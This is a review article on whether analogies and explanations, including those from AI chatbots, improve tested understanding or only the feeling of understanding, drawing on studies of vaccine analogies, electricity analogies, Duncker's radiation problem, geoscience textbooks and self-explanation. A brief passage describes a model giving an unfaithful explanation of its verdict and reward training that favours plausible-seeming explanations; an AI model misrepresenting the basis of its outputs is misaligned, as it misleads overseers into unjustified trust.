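# Do AI-generated analogies and explanations improve human understanding?

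## Understanding, the feeling of understanding, and how each is measured

Chatbots built on large language models now explain almost anything on request, often with an analogy. Researchers can check whether an explanation has worked by asking readers how well they think they understand the subject, or by testing them on a task without the explanation in front of them. The two measures often give different results, so much of the evidence on AI explanations depends on which one the researchers chose.

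Suppose a reader asks a chatbot how a vaccine works. The chatbot compares the immune system to a bank guard and the vaccine to a "Wanted" poster. Once the guard has studied the robber's face, he will spot the robber at the door. The reader finds this clear, but can't answer when a friend asks why protection takes about two weeks to build up after the injection. The analogy doesn't explain the delay, because the guard is ready as soon as he has studied the poster, whereas the immune system first has to multiply the cells that recognise the virus.

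An analogy explains an unfamiliar thing, the target (the vaccine), by comparing it to a familiar one, the source (the bank). The mapping matches their parts, here the guard to the immune system, the robber to the virus, and the picture to the fragment of virus in the injection. Perceived understanding is the reader's belief that the matter is clear, including any sudden sense of insight. Tested understanding is what the reader can answer, predict or solve without help after the explanation. The friend's question is a small transfer test, which uses problems that differ from the one explained. A question about a different vaccine would test near transfer. A question about why some allergies appear only on the second exposure, which also involves immune memory, would test far transfer.

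Felgendreff, Rebitschek and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining seasonality increases perceived effectiveness of influenza vaccination*, showed 1,554 unvaccinated German adults a table of the flu vaccine's benefits and side effects. One group saw only the table, another also read a 275-word plain text on how the vaccine works, and a third read the table and a 501-word story about a bank guard and his "Wanted" pictures. On a seven-point scale, readers rated the story about as understandable (5.36) as the plain text (5.47) or the table alone (5.29). On the question about the vaccine's mechanism, however, the plain-text group did clearly better than the table-only group, and the story group did no better than the table-only group. The story group did more often know that protection depends on how well the vaccine matches the season's viruses, which the story had illustrated.

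That result needs cautious interpretation. The story was nearly twice as long as the plain text, so online readers may have skimmed it, and the plot around the analogy could have distracted them. The knowledge test had only five questions and was unreliable, mainly because the mechanism question was so hard. Still, the gap could not have been predicted from the ratings.

Many studies would have missed an effect on understanding because they mainly measured something else. *Seatbelts and raincoats, or banks and castles* (Flusberg, Mackey and Semino, 2024) tested vaccine analogies adapted from ones that scientists and health workers use, such as comparing a vaccine to a seatbelt, which protects its wearer without ruling out injury. The main outcome was agreement with 24 statements of attitude and belief about vaccines. The 301 American participants also rated most messages about as understandable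 with an analogy as without one. Those who had read analogies wrote longer answers when asked how they would explain the point to a friend, but the longer answers may not have been more accurate.

The distinction matters just as much to people who are not trying to learn. Overseers must judge, correct or approve an AI's output, as when a doctor reads a suggested diagnosis or a programmer reviews generated code. They succeed when they accept the right answers and catch the wrong ones. An explanation that made every answer feel clear could increase both an overseer's confidence and their overreliance, which is accepting an AI's answer when it is wrong.

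### Plausibility, faithfulness and usefulness

Sun's (2026) doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, distinguishes three easily confused qualities of an explanation of a model's output. Plausibility is how coherent and convincing the explanation seems to its reader. Faithfulness is how accurately it reflects what produced the output. Utility, or usefulness, is whether it helps a person reach a goal, such as making a more accurate decision. One can measure utility as the change an explanation makes in what people can do or judge correctly.

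Jargon can make an explanation more satisfying without making it explain more. Some hard candies give off sparks of light when they break. In *How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon*, Cruz and Lombrozo (2025) gave some participants the explanation "Because candy is crushed, this can result in visible light", which only restates the fact. Others read versions that added colliding "charged leptons" and electromagnetic waves. These additions did not explain why crushing sugar produces light (crushing builds up static electricity, whose discharge the material absorbs and re-emits). Yet across three such topics, they raised average satisfaction from about 2.8 to 3.5. Readers did not find the jargon versions any easier to comprehend.

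Cruz and Lombrozo explain this by proposing that people notice the gap in a circular explanation and assume that the technical words fill it. Consistent with this, invented words such as "dryholysis" worked as well as real jargon, and adding jargon to a complete explanation did not make it more satisfying. The effect shrank when the researchers asked a follow-up question that only the complete version answered, and also when participants had to write an explanation themselves. The candy sentence is an empty explanation, meaning text that has the form of an explanation but adds no information the reader can use for the task.

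Faithfulness applies only to explanations of a model's own output. A fact-checking model might mark a claim false because its wording resembles other false claims, then explain the verdict with a paragraph about dates and places. A reader who finds the dates correct will trust the next verdict for a reason that played no part in the first. This is the unjustified confidence that Sun warns of. The paragraph might still teach the reader some history, so an unfaithful explanation can help people learn. Conversely, a full printout of the model's internal arithmetic would be perfectly faithful but help almost no one. Because it is hard to establish what produced an output, researchers often use indirect measures such as simulatability, which is how well an explanation lets someone predict what the system will do on other inputs.

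### Why the feeling misleads

*Illusions of Comprehension, Competence, and Remembering* (National Research Council, 1994), a review of the psychology, presents the feeling of comprehension as an inference from cues such as familiarity and ease, though people tend to treat it as a direct reading of what they know. In one experiment in the review, by Newton, students tapped out the rhythm of well-known songs and estimated that listeners would recognise half of them. Listeners recognised 2.5 percent. The tappers heard the whole tune in their heads, while the listeners heard only the taps. An expert who rates an explanation as clear is in a somewhat similar position, which is a reason to be wary of treating expert ratings as evidence of what a novice will get from it.

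Readers also misjudge their own understanding, even when they are looking for errors. In *The illusion of knowing*, Glenberg, Wilkinson and Epstein (1982) told 94 students that some texts contained contradictions and asked them to find them. Each contradiction was in the last two sentences. In one text, a sentence about erratic swings in voters' party loyalties was followed by one giving a reason for "this stability". Afterwards the students rated their comprehension from 1 to 4. Glenberg and colleagues counted an illusion of knowing whenever a student missed the contradiction but gave a rating of 3 or 4.

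The rate was lowest, at 6 percent, for single-paragraph texts whose final sentence presented the contradictory information as already established. It was highest, at 51 percent, when the same paragraph followed two others and its final sentence presented that information as new. Glenberg and colleagues suggest that readers assume they are following a text until they meet an obstacle, such as an unknown word. If that is right, fluent prose carries a particular risk because it removes those obstacles. The students expected only true-false questions, though, and the researchers acknowledge that expecting an essay might have made them try to understand more.

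A related finding is the illusion of explanatory depth, in which people overestimate how well they can explain how things work. *Understanding, fast and shallow* (Gaviria and Corredor, 2024) describes the procedure that Rozenblit and Keil used to establish it in 2002. Participants first learned to use a seven-point scale from examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. They then rated their understanding of how 48 things work, such as zippers and can openers. For four of these, they tried to write out the mechanism as a chain of causes with no gaps. They also answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation, and rated themselves again. Their ratings fell, by about half a standard deviation according to a later calculation from two of the studies. The drop was larger for mechanisms than for facts (such as capital cities), film plots, or procedures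 (such as cooking pasta).

The usual interpretation is that writing the explanation shows people the gaps in their knowledge. Before they try, they may be answering the easier question of whether they know how to operate a device, and mistaking that for knowing how it works. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* (2024) gives the example of someone pairing a phone with a wireless speaker who asks "How does this work?" to find out which button to press, not to learn about radio waves.

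In the first experiment of *Broad effects of shallow understanding* (Meyers, Gretton and colleagues, 2023), 240 people rated their understanding of six devices, explained one, and re-rated all six. Ratings also fell for the five devices they had not explained, which the usual reading does not predict. A second experiment added a control group that copied out a description of a room instead of explaining anything. Their ratings fell about half as much as those of people who had explained a device. A third experiment mixed devices with snow, earthquakes, trade and immigration, and the spillover persisted. For example, people who had failed to explain a zipper then gave lower ratings of their understanding of snow.

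So part of the classic drop in ratings comes from asking people twice. They may take the repeated question as a hint that their first answer was too high, or use the scale differently the second time. The rest could be a general loss of confidence. In the second experiment, explaining a device lowered people's ratings of how well they understood it more than copying text did, but the difference was barely significant on a one-sided test. A University of Waterloo thesis, *A Two-Effects Model of Explanation on Exposing the Illusion of Understanding*, extends this work to six experiments in all. It argues that failing at an explanation exposes particular gaps and also makes people feel less knowledgeable about most other topics. The best evidence for the first effect is that ratings fell more when people's written explanations fell further short of what they had claimed to know. This relationship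 held only for the items they had explained.

The second rating is still a self-rating, so lower confidence after an exercise does not show that people have become better judges of what they know. To show that, researchers testing AI explanations would also need to test what people know and compare them with a group that did not do the exercise. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* (2026) predicts that illusions of depth will grow as AI systems supply answers more easily. That is plausible, but settling it would take the same kind of test.

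### Overconfidence and relative accuracy

Researchers can compare readers' predictions with their test scores in two ways. In an invented example, two readers each study six texts, predict how many of ten questions they will get right on each, then take the tests and earn the same scores as each other.

| Text | Score (both readers) | Reader A's prediction | Reader B's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
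| 1 | 5 | 8 | 7 |
| 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| 3 | 8 | 9 | 5 |
| 4 | 6 | 8 | 6 |
| 5 | 4 | 6 | 5 |
| 6 | 7 | 9 | 5 |
| Mean | 5.5 | 7.5 | 5.5 |

Overconfidence is how much perceived understanding exceeds tested understanding, measured here as the average prediction minus the average score. It is 7.5 − 5.5 = 2 questions per text for Reader A and zero for Reader B.

Relative accuracy is the correlation between predictions and scores within one reader. It measures whether the texts a reader expects to do well on are the ones the reader does do well on. With $p_i$ for the prediction on text $i$, $s_i$ for the score, and bars for the means,

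$$r = \frac{\sum_i (p_i-\bar p)(s_i-\bar s)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (p_i-\bar p)^2 \,\sum_i (s_i-\bar s)^2}}$$

For Reader A this is 14.5 / √(13.5 × 17.5) = 0.94, close to the maximum of 1. For Reader B it is −0.5 / √(3.5 × 17.5) = −0.06, close to 0.

Reader A is badly overconfident but knows almost exactly which texts they understood best. Reader B's predictions are right on average, but Reader B can't tell which texts they understood better than others. Adding two points to every prediction changes the average error but not the correlation between predictions and scores, while shuffling the predictions among the texts changes the correlation but not the average error. Reader A will stop studying too early but will reread the right texts first. Reader B, who made the same low prediction for four of the texts, is as likely to spend an extra hour on text 3, which needed it least, as on text 2, which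 needed it most. In published studies of readers who get no special help, the average correlation is usually between 0.2 and 0.3.

Overconfidence can fall without readers getting better at judging how much they have understood. For example, it would fall to zero if an explanation raised Reader A's scores by two points and left Reader A's predictions unchanged. Researchers therefore need to report the predictions and the scores as well as the difference between them.

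### Language models, rewards and experiments

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It assigns a probability to every possible next token, selects one, adds it to the text and repeats. Training on a very large body of writing sets the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine those probabilities. Many current models write intermediate text, called a reasoning trace, before the answer. The model generates the trace, the answer and any later explanation of the answer by the same procedure, which doesn't guarantee that the explanation describes the computation behind the answer.

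After this first training, developers usually adjust a model by reinforcement learning. The model produces outputs, a judge scores each one with a number called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters to make high-reward outputs more likely. The judge may be a person, another model, or a program that checks whether an answer is correct. If people score explanations straight after reading them, training will favour explanations that seem good, whether or not they are useful. A reward based on what readers can do afterwards would target usefulness directly, but it takes more work, because someone has to take a test.

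In a randomized experiment, researchers assign explanations to participants at random. If readers chose for themselves, those who picked the analogy might already differ from the rest in knowledge or patience, and the researchers could not tell that difference from the effect of the text. Felgendreff and colleagues first sorted people by their confidence in the authorities that approve vaccines, then randomized within those groups. They did not measure participants' prior knowledge, though with about 500 people in each group a large difference is unlikely. What the comparison group receives also matters, because an explanation may easily improve understanding more than no explanation does, yet less than a plain paragraph does.

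Tests differ in length and difficulty, so researchers put their results on a common scale with a standardized effect size. The most common is Cohen's *d*, the difference between two group means divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores spread around the mean. On the flu knowledge test, the mean proportion of correct answers was 0.66 for readers of the plain text and 0.62 for readers of the bank story, with standard deviations of 0.29 and 0.26. Dividing the difference of 0.04 by a typical standard deviation of about 0.28 gives roughly 0.14; Felgendreff and colleagues report 0.13, calculated from unrounded figures. The difference is a fifth of one question on a five-question test. An effect of this size would put the average reader of the plain text at about the 55th percentile of the story group. A common rule of thumb treats 0.2 as small, 0.5 as medium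 and 0.8 as large, but the effect size depends on the test as well as the explanation. An unreliable test adds noise to every score, which widens the spread and makes a real difference look smaller.

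## Experiments with analogies written by people

In the 1980s psychologists turned from puzzles of the form "horse is to donkey as wolf is to what?" to the longer analogies that people use to explain things and solve problems. The researchers wrote these analogies themselves or took them from textbooks, then tested what people could do after reading them. The results give some idea of how much a competently written analogy can help, whether a person or an AI wrote it.

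### How an analogy carries knowledge across

Gentner (1983), in *Structure-Mapping*, proposed that an analogy carries over relations from the source to the target, but not features. A feature belongs to one thing, as wetness belongs to water, while a relation links two or more things, as when a pump pushes water. A battery is like a reservoir because both store energy and release it to drive something else. People who hear this comparison don't conclude that batteries are wet, and it would be no stronger if both were cylindrical.

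The most common analogy for electricity is water flowing through pipes, which Gentner and Gentner (1983) analyse in *Flowing Waters or Teeming Crowds*. A reader first has to match the parts of the water system to those of an electric circuit. The table shows these matches and those for another popular analogy, in which the current is a moving crowd (of mice, in the version Gentner and Gentner taught).

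| Electric circuit | Water | Crowd |
|---|---|---|
| Wire | Pipe | Wide corridor |
| Battery | Reservoir or pump | Loudspeaker urging the mice on |
| Resistor | Narrow section of pipe | Gate in a barrier |
| Voltage | Water pressure | Forward pressure of the mice |
| Current | Water passing a point each second | Mice passing a point each second |
| Resistance | Narrowness of the pipe | Narrowness of the gate |

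The reader then drops the features of water and keeps the relations among its parts. If the mapping pairs each part $b_i$ of the source (Gentner calls it the base) with a part $t_i$ of the target, any relation between two parts of the source becomes a guess about the target:

$$\text{REL}(b_i, b_j) \;\rightarrow\; \text{REL}(t_i, t_j)$$

Gentner's systematicity principle holds that people using an analogy prefer to transfer relations that belong to a connected system, often one of cause and effect, over isolated ones. Someone who hears that an atom is like the solar system may infer that the nucleus is heavier than the electron, but not that it is hotter, because the sun's mass helps determine which body circles which, while its heat does not affect the orbits. In the water system, higher pressure causes more flow and a narrower pipe causes less. Applied to electricity, these relations imply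 that current rises with voltage and falls with resistance, which is Ohm's law (current equals voltage divided by resistance).

A good analogy also lets readers infer things its author never stated. For example, comparing batteries to water tanks can help a reader predict what happens when a second, identical battery is added to a circuit. Stacking one tank on another doubles the height of the water, which doubles the pressure at the outlet and the flow. Putting the tanks side by side leaves the height, pressure and flow unchanged, though the supply lasts longer. Batteries behave the same way. If one 6-volt battery drives 2 amperes through a 3-ohm resistor, two connected end to end drive 4 amperes, and two side by side still drive 2.

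Some inferences from an analogy fail, however. Comparing electric current to water in a pipe suggests that current would pour out of a cut wire, when in fact it stops. Gentner (2025), in the encyclopedia article *Analogy*, says that people should check whether an inference fits the mapping, whether it contradicts what they know about the target, and sometimes whether it bears on their goal. The second check is hard for novices because they don't know the target yet, so they may not notice where the comparison fails unless the writer points it out.

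The theory therefore predicts that a good explanatory analogy shares a system of relations with its target, even if the two look different. A bad one shares only appearances, as in "a sunflower looks like the sun", or lacks the relation needed to answer the reader's question. The one point on which the bank story helped in the flu-vaccine experiment fits this prediction. The vaccine has to match the virus, just as the guard's picture has to match the robber.

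For early evidence, Gentner asked people to write down what comparisons such as "a cigarette is like a time bomb" meant. They wrote mostly about relations, and they rated as most apt the comparisons for which they had written the most relational information. This supports the theory as an account of which comparisons people find apt, but it doesn't show which ones teach them more.

### What people infer from water and from crowds

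Gentner and Gentner tested whether people reason with an analogy or only borrow its vocabulary. One test question was about adding a second resistor side by side with the first. This gives the current another route, so the total doubles, to 4 amperes in the example above. Water behaves similarly, since two narrow pipes side by side carry more than one. But people tend to picture a narrow pipe as an obstacle and conclude that two obstacles reduce the flow. The crowd analogy makes the right answer easier to see, because two gates let through twice as many mice as one. One interviewee who was thinking of pipes predicted less current, then quickly reached the right answer when the experimenter suggested thinking of a crowd.

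In the first experiment, 36 students answered circuit questions and then reported how they had pictured electricity. The analysis covered the 15 who had used one picture throughout. The seven who thought of a fluid did better on batteries than on resistors, and the eight who thought of moving objects did the reverse. The groups were very small, and the result is right at the conventional threshold for statistical significance. The students also came with their own analogies, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

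In the second experiment, 18 people each learned one of three analogies from a one-page description: the crowd, water from a pump, or water from a reservoir. When asked about two resistors side by side, 93 percent of the crowd group's answers were that the current would be at least as high as with one resistor, compared with 63 percent for the two water groups combined. This scoring was lenient because it accepted "the same" as an answer, when the current is actually higher. On another task that counted only the correct answer, the crowd group scored 71 percent and the water groups scored 50 and 40 percent, but the differences were not statistically significant.

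The reservoir group should have done best on batteries but did not. Gentner and Gentner found a likely reason, which is that the group got only 35 percent of the questions about rates of water flow right. In later interviews, even college-educated people described the flow as strong at the source and weaker further along the pipe, when it is the same throughout. People made the corresponding mistake about current. A student in ECLIPSE, a set of projects that collected learners' ideas about science, reasoned from water flow that current slows down only at the resistor.

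So a single analogy can leave a reader with a misconception if it hides a relation in the target or if the reader already misunderstands the source. A second analogy can fix the first problem, as the crowd analogy did for the interviewee. A reader who misunderstands plumbing needs either to learn how plumbing works or to see an analogy with a different source.

### The radiation problem

Readers may also understand an analogy but fail to use it. Gick and Holyoak (1980), in *Analogical Problem Solving*, studied this with a puzzle by the psychologist Karl Duncker. A doctor has a ray that can destroy a stomach tumour, but at the necessary strength it also destroys the healthy tissue in its path. Weaker rays spare the tissue but don't affect the tumour. The solution they studied is to aim several weak rays from different directions so that the rays meet at the tumour.

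Some participants first read about a general who wants to capture a fortress at the centre of a country. Many roads lead to the fortress, but all are mined so that small groups can pass safely while a large force would set off the explosives. The general splits his army into small groups and sends them down different roads to reach the fortress at the same time. The fortress corresponds to the tumour, the army to the rays, and the divided attack to the weak beams. The analogy is imperfect because the mines would destroy the army itself, whereas strong rays destroy the tissue they pass through.

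Pedone (2001) summarises the solution rates from these experiments and a 1983 follow-up. About 10 percent of people found the converging-rays solution unaided, and about 30 percent found it after reading the fortress story. When the experimenters then told people to use the story, about another 50 percent found it, for a total of about 80 percent.

The hint therefore made more difference than the story did on its own. Half the participants could apply the analogy but hadn't thought to. In one experiment, people who had memorised the story along with two unrelated ones could still retrieve it and work out the solution when told that it might help. Bauernschmidt replicated the advantage of a hint in *Analogical problem solving and prospective memory*, a Purdue University thesis.

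Gick and Holyoak also recorded people thinking aloud. One participant, who had read the fortress story, suggested repeated treatments with a weak ray, then rejected the idea because weak rays don't affect the tumour. The experimenter asked whether it might help to go back to the story. The participant recalled that the general had divided his army, and proposed attacking the tumour from several directions at once.

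An analogy may also narrow people's thinking. Among participants who read no story, 30 percent suggested treating the healthy tissue directly, for example by shielding it with lead. Nobody suggested this after reading about the divided army or a version in which the general uses a single open road. The groups were too small for a reliable comparison, but one participant said he liked his first solution so much that he found it hard to think of others.

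Gentner argues that people fail to notice the analogy because memory tends to retrieve things that look alike on the surface, and a fortress does not look like a tumour. Critics objected that memorising an experimenter's stories is nothing like ordinary life. Her encyclopedia article describes a 2015 experiment by Trench and Minervino that addressed this objection with popular films participants had already seen, such as *Jurassic Park*. They asked people to argue persuasively about situations that paralleled scenes from the films. When a situation also resembled the film on the surface, 70 percent of people drew on the film, compared with 30 percent when the two shared only underlying relations. Experts in a field are better at retrieving cases by their underlying relations.

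When an explanation includes an analogy, readers don't have to search their memory for one. But they have to recall it themselves when they later face a new problem without a reminder, which is difficult. A far-transfer test can detect a failure to recall the analogy, but a comprehension question asked right after the passage won't.

Comparing examples may help because it draws attention to the structure they share and makes that structure easier to recall later. The evidence Gentner cites includes a 2013 meta-analysis of learning from case comparisons, by Alfieri, Nokes-Malach and Schunn, and a 2007 study in which middle-school pupils learned algebra better when they explicitly compared worked examples. Those pupils compared the examples themselves, which readers of most textbook analogies don't have to do.

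### Bare analogies and readers' confidence

*Do Analogies in Geoscience Textbooks Inflate Judgments of Understanding?* (Griffin, Hildenbrand and Wiley, 2025) cites an audit by Poe and colleagues of seven widely used textbooks and online courses in introductory geoscience. The audit found 874 analogies, 81 percent of which came without a mapping, meaning an explanation of how the two things compared correspond. Typically the author just stated that a geological process was like a familiar object or event.

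Readers who don't work out an analogy's mapping may come away with only a sense that the subject is familiar. *Analogies in Geology Textbooks May Create Illusions of Understanding* (Griffin, Jaeger and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 76 students and 28 textbook analogies. Half the students saw sentences about geological concepts with the analogies, and half saw them without. On five-point scales, all the students rated how familiar each concept was and how much of a short text about it they expected to understand. Average familiarity was 2.90 with analogies and 2.03 without, and predicted understanding was 3.24 with analogies and 2.62 without. (The paper seems to have swapped the effect sizes for the two measures. It gives a *d* of 1.02 for predicted understanding, but the means and standard deviations imply about 0.8.) Students predicted higher understanding when they knew the everyday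 object in the analogy better, and this link was stronger when the sentence contained the analogy.

The first experiment in the 2025 paper repeated the exercise with 61 students and 37 concepts. For example, one sentence explained that magma rises because it is less dense than solid rock, and the analogy version added that oil likewise rises above the vinegar in salad dressing. Predicted understanding averaged 3.45 out of 5 with analogies and 2.96 without, a difference of about 0.7 standard deviations. None of the 37 concepts had a lower average rating with its analogy. The analogies also made the sentences longer and more complex, qualities otherwise associated with lower ratings in both groups.

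Neither of these experiments tested what students understood, so the higher ratings could have been justified. In a second experiment, Griffin, Hildenbrand and Wiley put the same sentences back into textbook passages of about 1,000 words. Fifty-four students each read six passages, either all with analogies or all without. After each passage they predicted how many of five test questions they would answer correctly, and they took the tests at the end. The questions required inferences about causes in geology and did not mention the analogies.

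This time the analogies had no effect on the predictions or on overall test scores. On two of the six topics, weathering and uplift, scores were about half a standard deviation lower with analogies. One of these differences was statistically significant, and the other just missed significance. They are weak evidence of harm, because testing six topics separately makes a chance finding more likely, and the analysis of all six together gave no sign that the effect varied by topic. With only 54 students, the experiment could also have missed a small benefit.

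Students in both groups were overconfident, predicting on average 1.19 more correct answers per test than they achieved. Griffin, Hildenbrand and Wiley suggest that a return of this overconfidence could explain why, in studies of the illusion of explanatory depth, people's ratings of their own understanding recover after they read an expert's explanation. Researchers had taken the recovery as a sign that participants had understood the expert.

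The rise in confidence may have disappeared because the analogy sentences made up only about a quarter of each passage, so the rest of the text could outweigh them. The question had also changed, from how well students would understand a text to how many test items they would get right. The researchers suggest that students who skim a textbook for key sentences are in a similar position to those in the first experiment. The same could be true of someone who asks a chatbot a quick question and gets two sentences and an analogy, though none of these studies tested that.

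Earlier work with whole texts had also found no general rise in confidence. Jaeger and Wiley's 2015 study, *Reading an analogy can cause the illusion of comprehension*, used an analogy with a detailed mapping. According to Griffin, Hildenbrand and Wiley, the overconfidence in that study came mostly from lower test scores, as it did for the weathering passage in their own study. Students do report that texts with analogies are more interesting, more enjoyable and easier to understand, so an evaluation that used only those ratings would have favoured the analogies.

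### Knowing which texts one has understood

Analogies may affect relative accuracy, the correlation between a reader's predicted and actual test scores, even when they leave average confidence unchanged. Wiley, Jaeger and colleagues (2018) tested this in *When Analogies Harm*. In their first experiment, 83 students read five science texts. Half the students read versions that also included an analogy, such as comparing the eye to a camera or the circulatory system to a city's plumbing. All the students predicted their score after each text, took the tests, and then said what they had based their predictions on. A second experiment, with 98 students, used six texts and revised analogies.

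Some students had relied on surface cues, such as how interesting a text was or how well they would remember it. Others had come closer to testing themselves, for example by trying to explain the main ideas in their heads. The table gives the average correlation for each group.

| Basis for predictions | Experiment | Without analogies | With analogies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surface cues | First | 0.20 | −0.13 |
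| Surface cues | Second | 0.19 | −0.12 |
| Testing their own grasp | First | 0.19 | 0.36 |
| Testing their own grasp | Second | 0.21 | 0.35 |

Among students who relied on surface cues to judge their understanding, those who read analogies tended to do worst on the topics they thought they had understood best, so they would have reread the wrong texts. More than 60 percent of all students relied on surface cues. Among students who read analogies, those who tested themselves judged their understanding clearly more accurately in both experiments. Analogies made the students who relied on surface cues less accurate, but this effect was statistically significant only in the second experiment.

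Wiley and colleagues suggest that a reader finds some analogies more familiar or interesting than others, which raises confidence on some topics and lowers it on others. Readers may also judge how well they understand the source of an analogy instead of its target. For example, one text compared global warming to a parked car heating up in the sun, and someone who understands why the car gets hot may feel equally sure about global warming.

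Because students had sorted themselves into the two groups and described their methods only after the tests, the difference might reflect some other trait. A third experiment therefore assigned 100 students at random to one of two instructions. Half were told to consider whether they could answer questions about how and why a process occurs, or explain it to a friend. The rest were told to consider how easy, interesting or familiar the text seemed. The average correlation was 0.34 for the first group and 0.06 for the second. The advantage was smaller and not significant on two alternative measures of relative accuracy. Since everyone read texts with analogies, the experiment can't show whether self-testing would have helped just as much without them.

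### When analogies help

The second of these experiments is also the best evidence here that a textbook-style analogy can improve test scores. In the first, the analogies made no difference to scores. The researchers then dropped a text that compared the atom to the solar system, because its analogy hadn't helped, and moved the remaining analogies from the beginning of the texts to the points they explained. In the text on weather patterns, the reader learns that winds blow from high to low pressure and then imagines air escaping from a balloon. When the text later describes wind dragging warm surface water across the Pacific, the reader imagines the same air pushing a sheet of paper. After these changes, the average score was about 2.6 out of 5 with analogies and 2.2 without them, a difference of roughly half a standard deviation.

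Part of that gain may come from repetition. The balloon passages restate twice that air moves from higher to lower pressure, and one test question covers this point. The comparison group read a shorter text, not a plain explanation of the same length.

Explaining how an analogy maps onto its subject seems to help, particularly with pictures. *Effects of instructional analogies on illusions of understanding in Introductory Geoscience*, an undated project poster by Wiley, Griffin and colleagues, compares simple and elaborated analogies in textbook excerpts. The simple version tells readers that continental glaciers spread under gravity, like honey poured onto a plate. The elaborated version adds that honey is too weak to build up into a column, so it flows outward from where it lands and forms a wide, thin layer. The researchers report that elaboration with images improved test scores and relative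 accuracy. The poster gives no sample sizes, so the size and reliability of the benefit are hard to judge. It also states that simple analogies inflate readers' judgments, which partly conflicts with the 2025 experiment, where they did not do so for whole passages.

Elaborating an analogy won't help if the reader doesn't know the source. In the 2024 study, most students gave the highest possible familiarity rating to blankets, floating ice cubes and opening a bottle of soda. Most gave the lowest possible rating to adding ballast to a submarine and to using a giant rasp, both of which textbook authors had chosen as everyday comparisons.

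Teachers can also ask students to create their own analogies. *Teaching Postsecondary Students to Use Analogies as a Cognitive Learning Strategy* describes a biology course in which 179 students' analogies improved with practice. Better analogies did not predict better course performance, and the study had no control group.

The same analogy can help one reader and hinder another. Wiley and colleagues describe a 2016 study by Jaeger, Taylor and Wiley on El Niño, the periodic warming of the Pacific. Students with weak spatial skills understood it better when the text used an analogy throughout, while those with strong spatial skills did better without one. The researchers suggested that the stronger students could build a mental model on their own and that the analogy interfered. In 2000, Donnelly and McDaniel similarly suggested that an analogy may constrain or oversimplify the thinking of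 readers who already know the subject.

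## Experiments with explanations written by people

Most explanations contain no analogy. A teacher, textbook or video usually just describes how something works and why. Education researchers call this an instructional explanation, and have compared it with no explanation, with misleading explanations, and with asking learners to work things out for themselves. Some have also changed only an explanation's delivery, or added irrelevant material, to see whether learning and the feeling of learning change together.

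### Why explanations often fail to teach

In 2008 the psychologists Jörg Wittwer and Alexander Renkl set out why instructional explanations often don't work. *Learning Science and the Illusion of Understanding* (Hörnlein and Kulgemeyer, 2025) builds on their account. Learners have to construct the meaning of an explanation from what they already know, so an explanation that ignores their existing knowledge may not help. They also have to apply the new idea to retain it.

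If a pupil believes that a thrown ball carries a store of force, and a teacher explains that friction slows the ball down, the pupil may think that friction drains the store. The pupil then still holds the mistaken idea, even though the explanation was correct and the pupil found it easy to follow.

An explanation can help more if learners are first shown where their own idea goes wrong. *Are instructional explanations more effective in the context of an impasse?* (2008) describes an experiment in which two groups read the same explanation, but only one also read a passage pointing out the conflict between their understanding and the text. That group recalled more correct information, came up with more solutions to transfer problems and showed fewer mistaken ideas. Part of the benefit may have come from the extra information in the passage, since it told readers what was wrong.

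Explanations can also take the place of the learner's own reasoning. Schworm and Renkl (2002), in *Learning by Solved Example Problems*, taught 80 student teachers to design worked examples, which are problems shown with their full solutions. The student teachers compared better and worse designs on a computer. At 13 points, the program prompted half of them to write down why one design was better. Half of those prompted and half of the rest could click a button to hear an expert teacher's answer, which made four groups of 20.

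| Group | Test score (out of 34) | Perceived learning (1 to 6) | Minutes spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| No prompts, no expert | 20.4 | 3.6 | 24 |
| Expert's explanations only | 22.8 | 4.2 | 30 |
| Prompts to explain only | 25.8 | 4.0 | 47 |
| Both | 23.9 | 3.8 | 50 |

People who could hear the expert's explanations scored higher than those who couldn't if they had no prompts, but lower if they did. The likely reason is that some people listened to the answer instead of working it out. Those who could hear the expert wrote down about 17 points of their own and those who couldn't wrote 20, though the difference was significant only on a one-sided test.

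People who had only the expert's explanations rated their own learning highest, yet scored three points lower than those who had only the prompts. The groups were small and their ratings differed little, so this is weak evidence that explanations mislead people about how much they have learned. The prompts also nearly doubled the time people spent. Schworm and Renkl argue that time can't explain the results, because it barely predicted scores, while the number of points people made in writing predicted them well.

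### Explaining to oneself

Self-explanation is a learner's attempt to work out why a step follows or how two ideas connect. Some learners do this without being asked, and teachers can encourage others with prompts such as "Explain this concept". These prompts contain no information about the subject.

Clearing House Unterricht's *Self-explanation as a learning strategy* (2023) reviews a 2018 meta-analysis by Bisra and colleagues, which combined 64 studies with a total of 5,917 learners. Prompts to self-explain improved learning by an average of *g* = 0.55 (confidence interval 0.45 to 0.65). Hedges' *g* is a version of Cohen's *d* that corrects for small samples. An effect of this size would put the average learner who received prompts at about the 71st percentile of those who did not.

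The benefit of self-explanation depended on the comparison group. Clearing House Unterricht lists an effect size of 0.67 compared with learners who got no additional explanation, and 0.35 compared with learners who got an instructional explanation. The second figure comes from only six comparisons, but it is more relevant to someone deciding whether to ask for an explanation or attempt their own. Prompts to explain a concept had a much larger effect (0.87) than prompts to explain one's own planning or performance (0.19).

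Some of the benefit may come from extra study time. The average effect was 0.72 in the 16 comparisons where the self-explaining group spent longer, and 0.41 in the five where all groups spent the same amount of time. This difference was not statistically significant, and most studies did not report study times. The overall average also includes six comparisons from East Asia with a mean effect of 1.91, which is extremely large for education research. The averages for North America (0.53) and Europe (0.48) are probably a better guide.

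*Promoting self-explanation to improve mathematics learning* (Rittle-Johnson, Durkin and Loehr, 2017), a meta-analysis, found small to moderate gains on tests given straight after self-explanation exercises. It found much less evidence that the gains last or appear in ordinary classrooms. The immediate effect was stronger when learners had help producing good explanations, which makes sense because learners without help may get stuck or explain a step wrongly.

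Clearing House Unterricht describes a study in which 124 eighth-grade biology pupils used a computer simulation to predict how populations of predators and prey would change. Some pupils then had to interpret the results themselves, some received a complete interpretation from the program, and some got no help. Those who wrote their own interpretation did best on the later tests, followed by those who received one. The researchers randomly assigned whole classes to the three groups, so differences between the classes could account for part of the result.

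### Physics videos that teach a mistake

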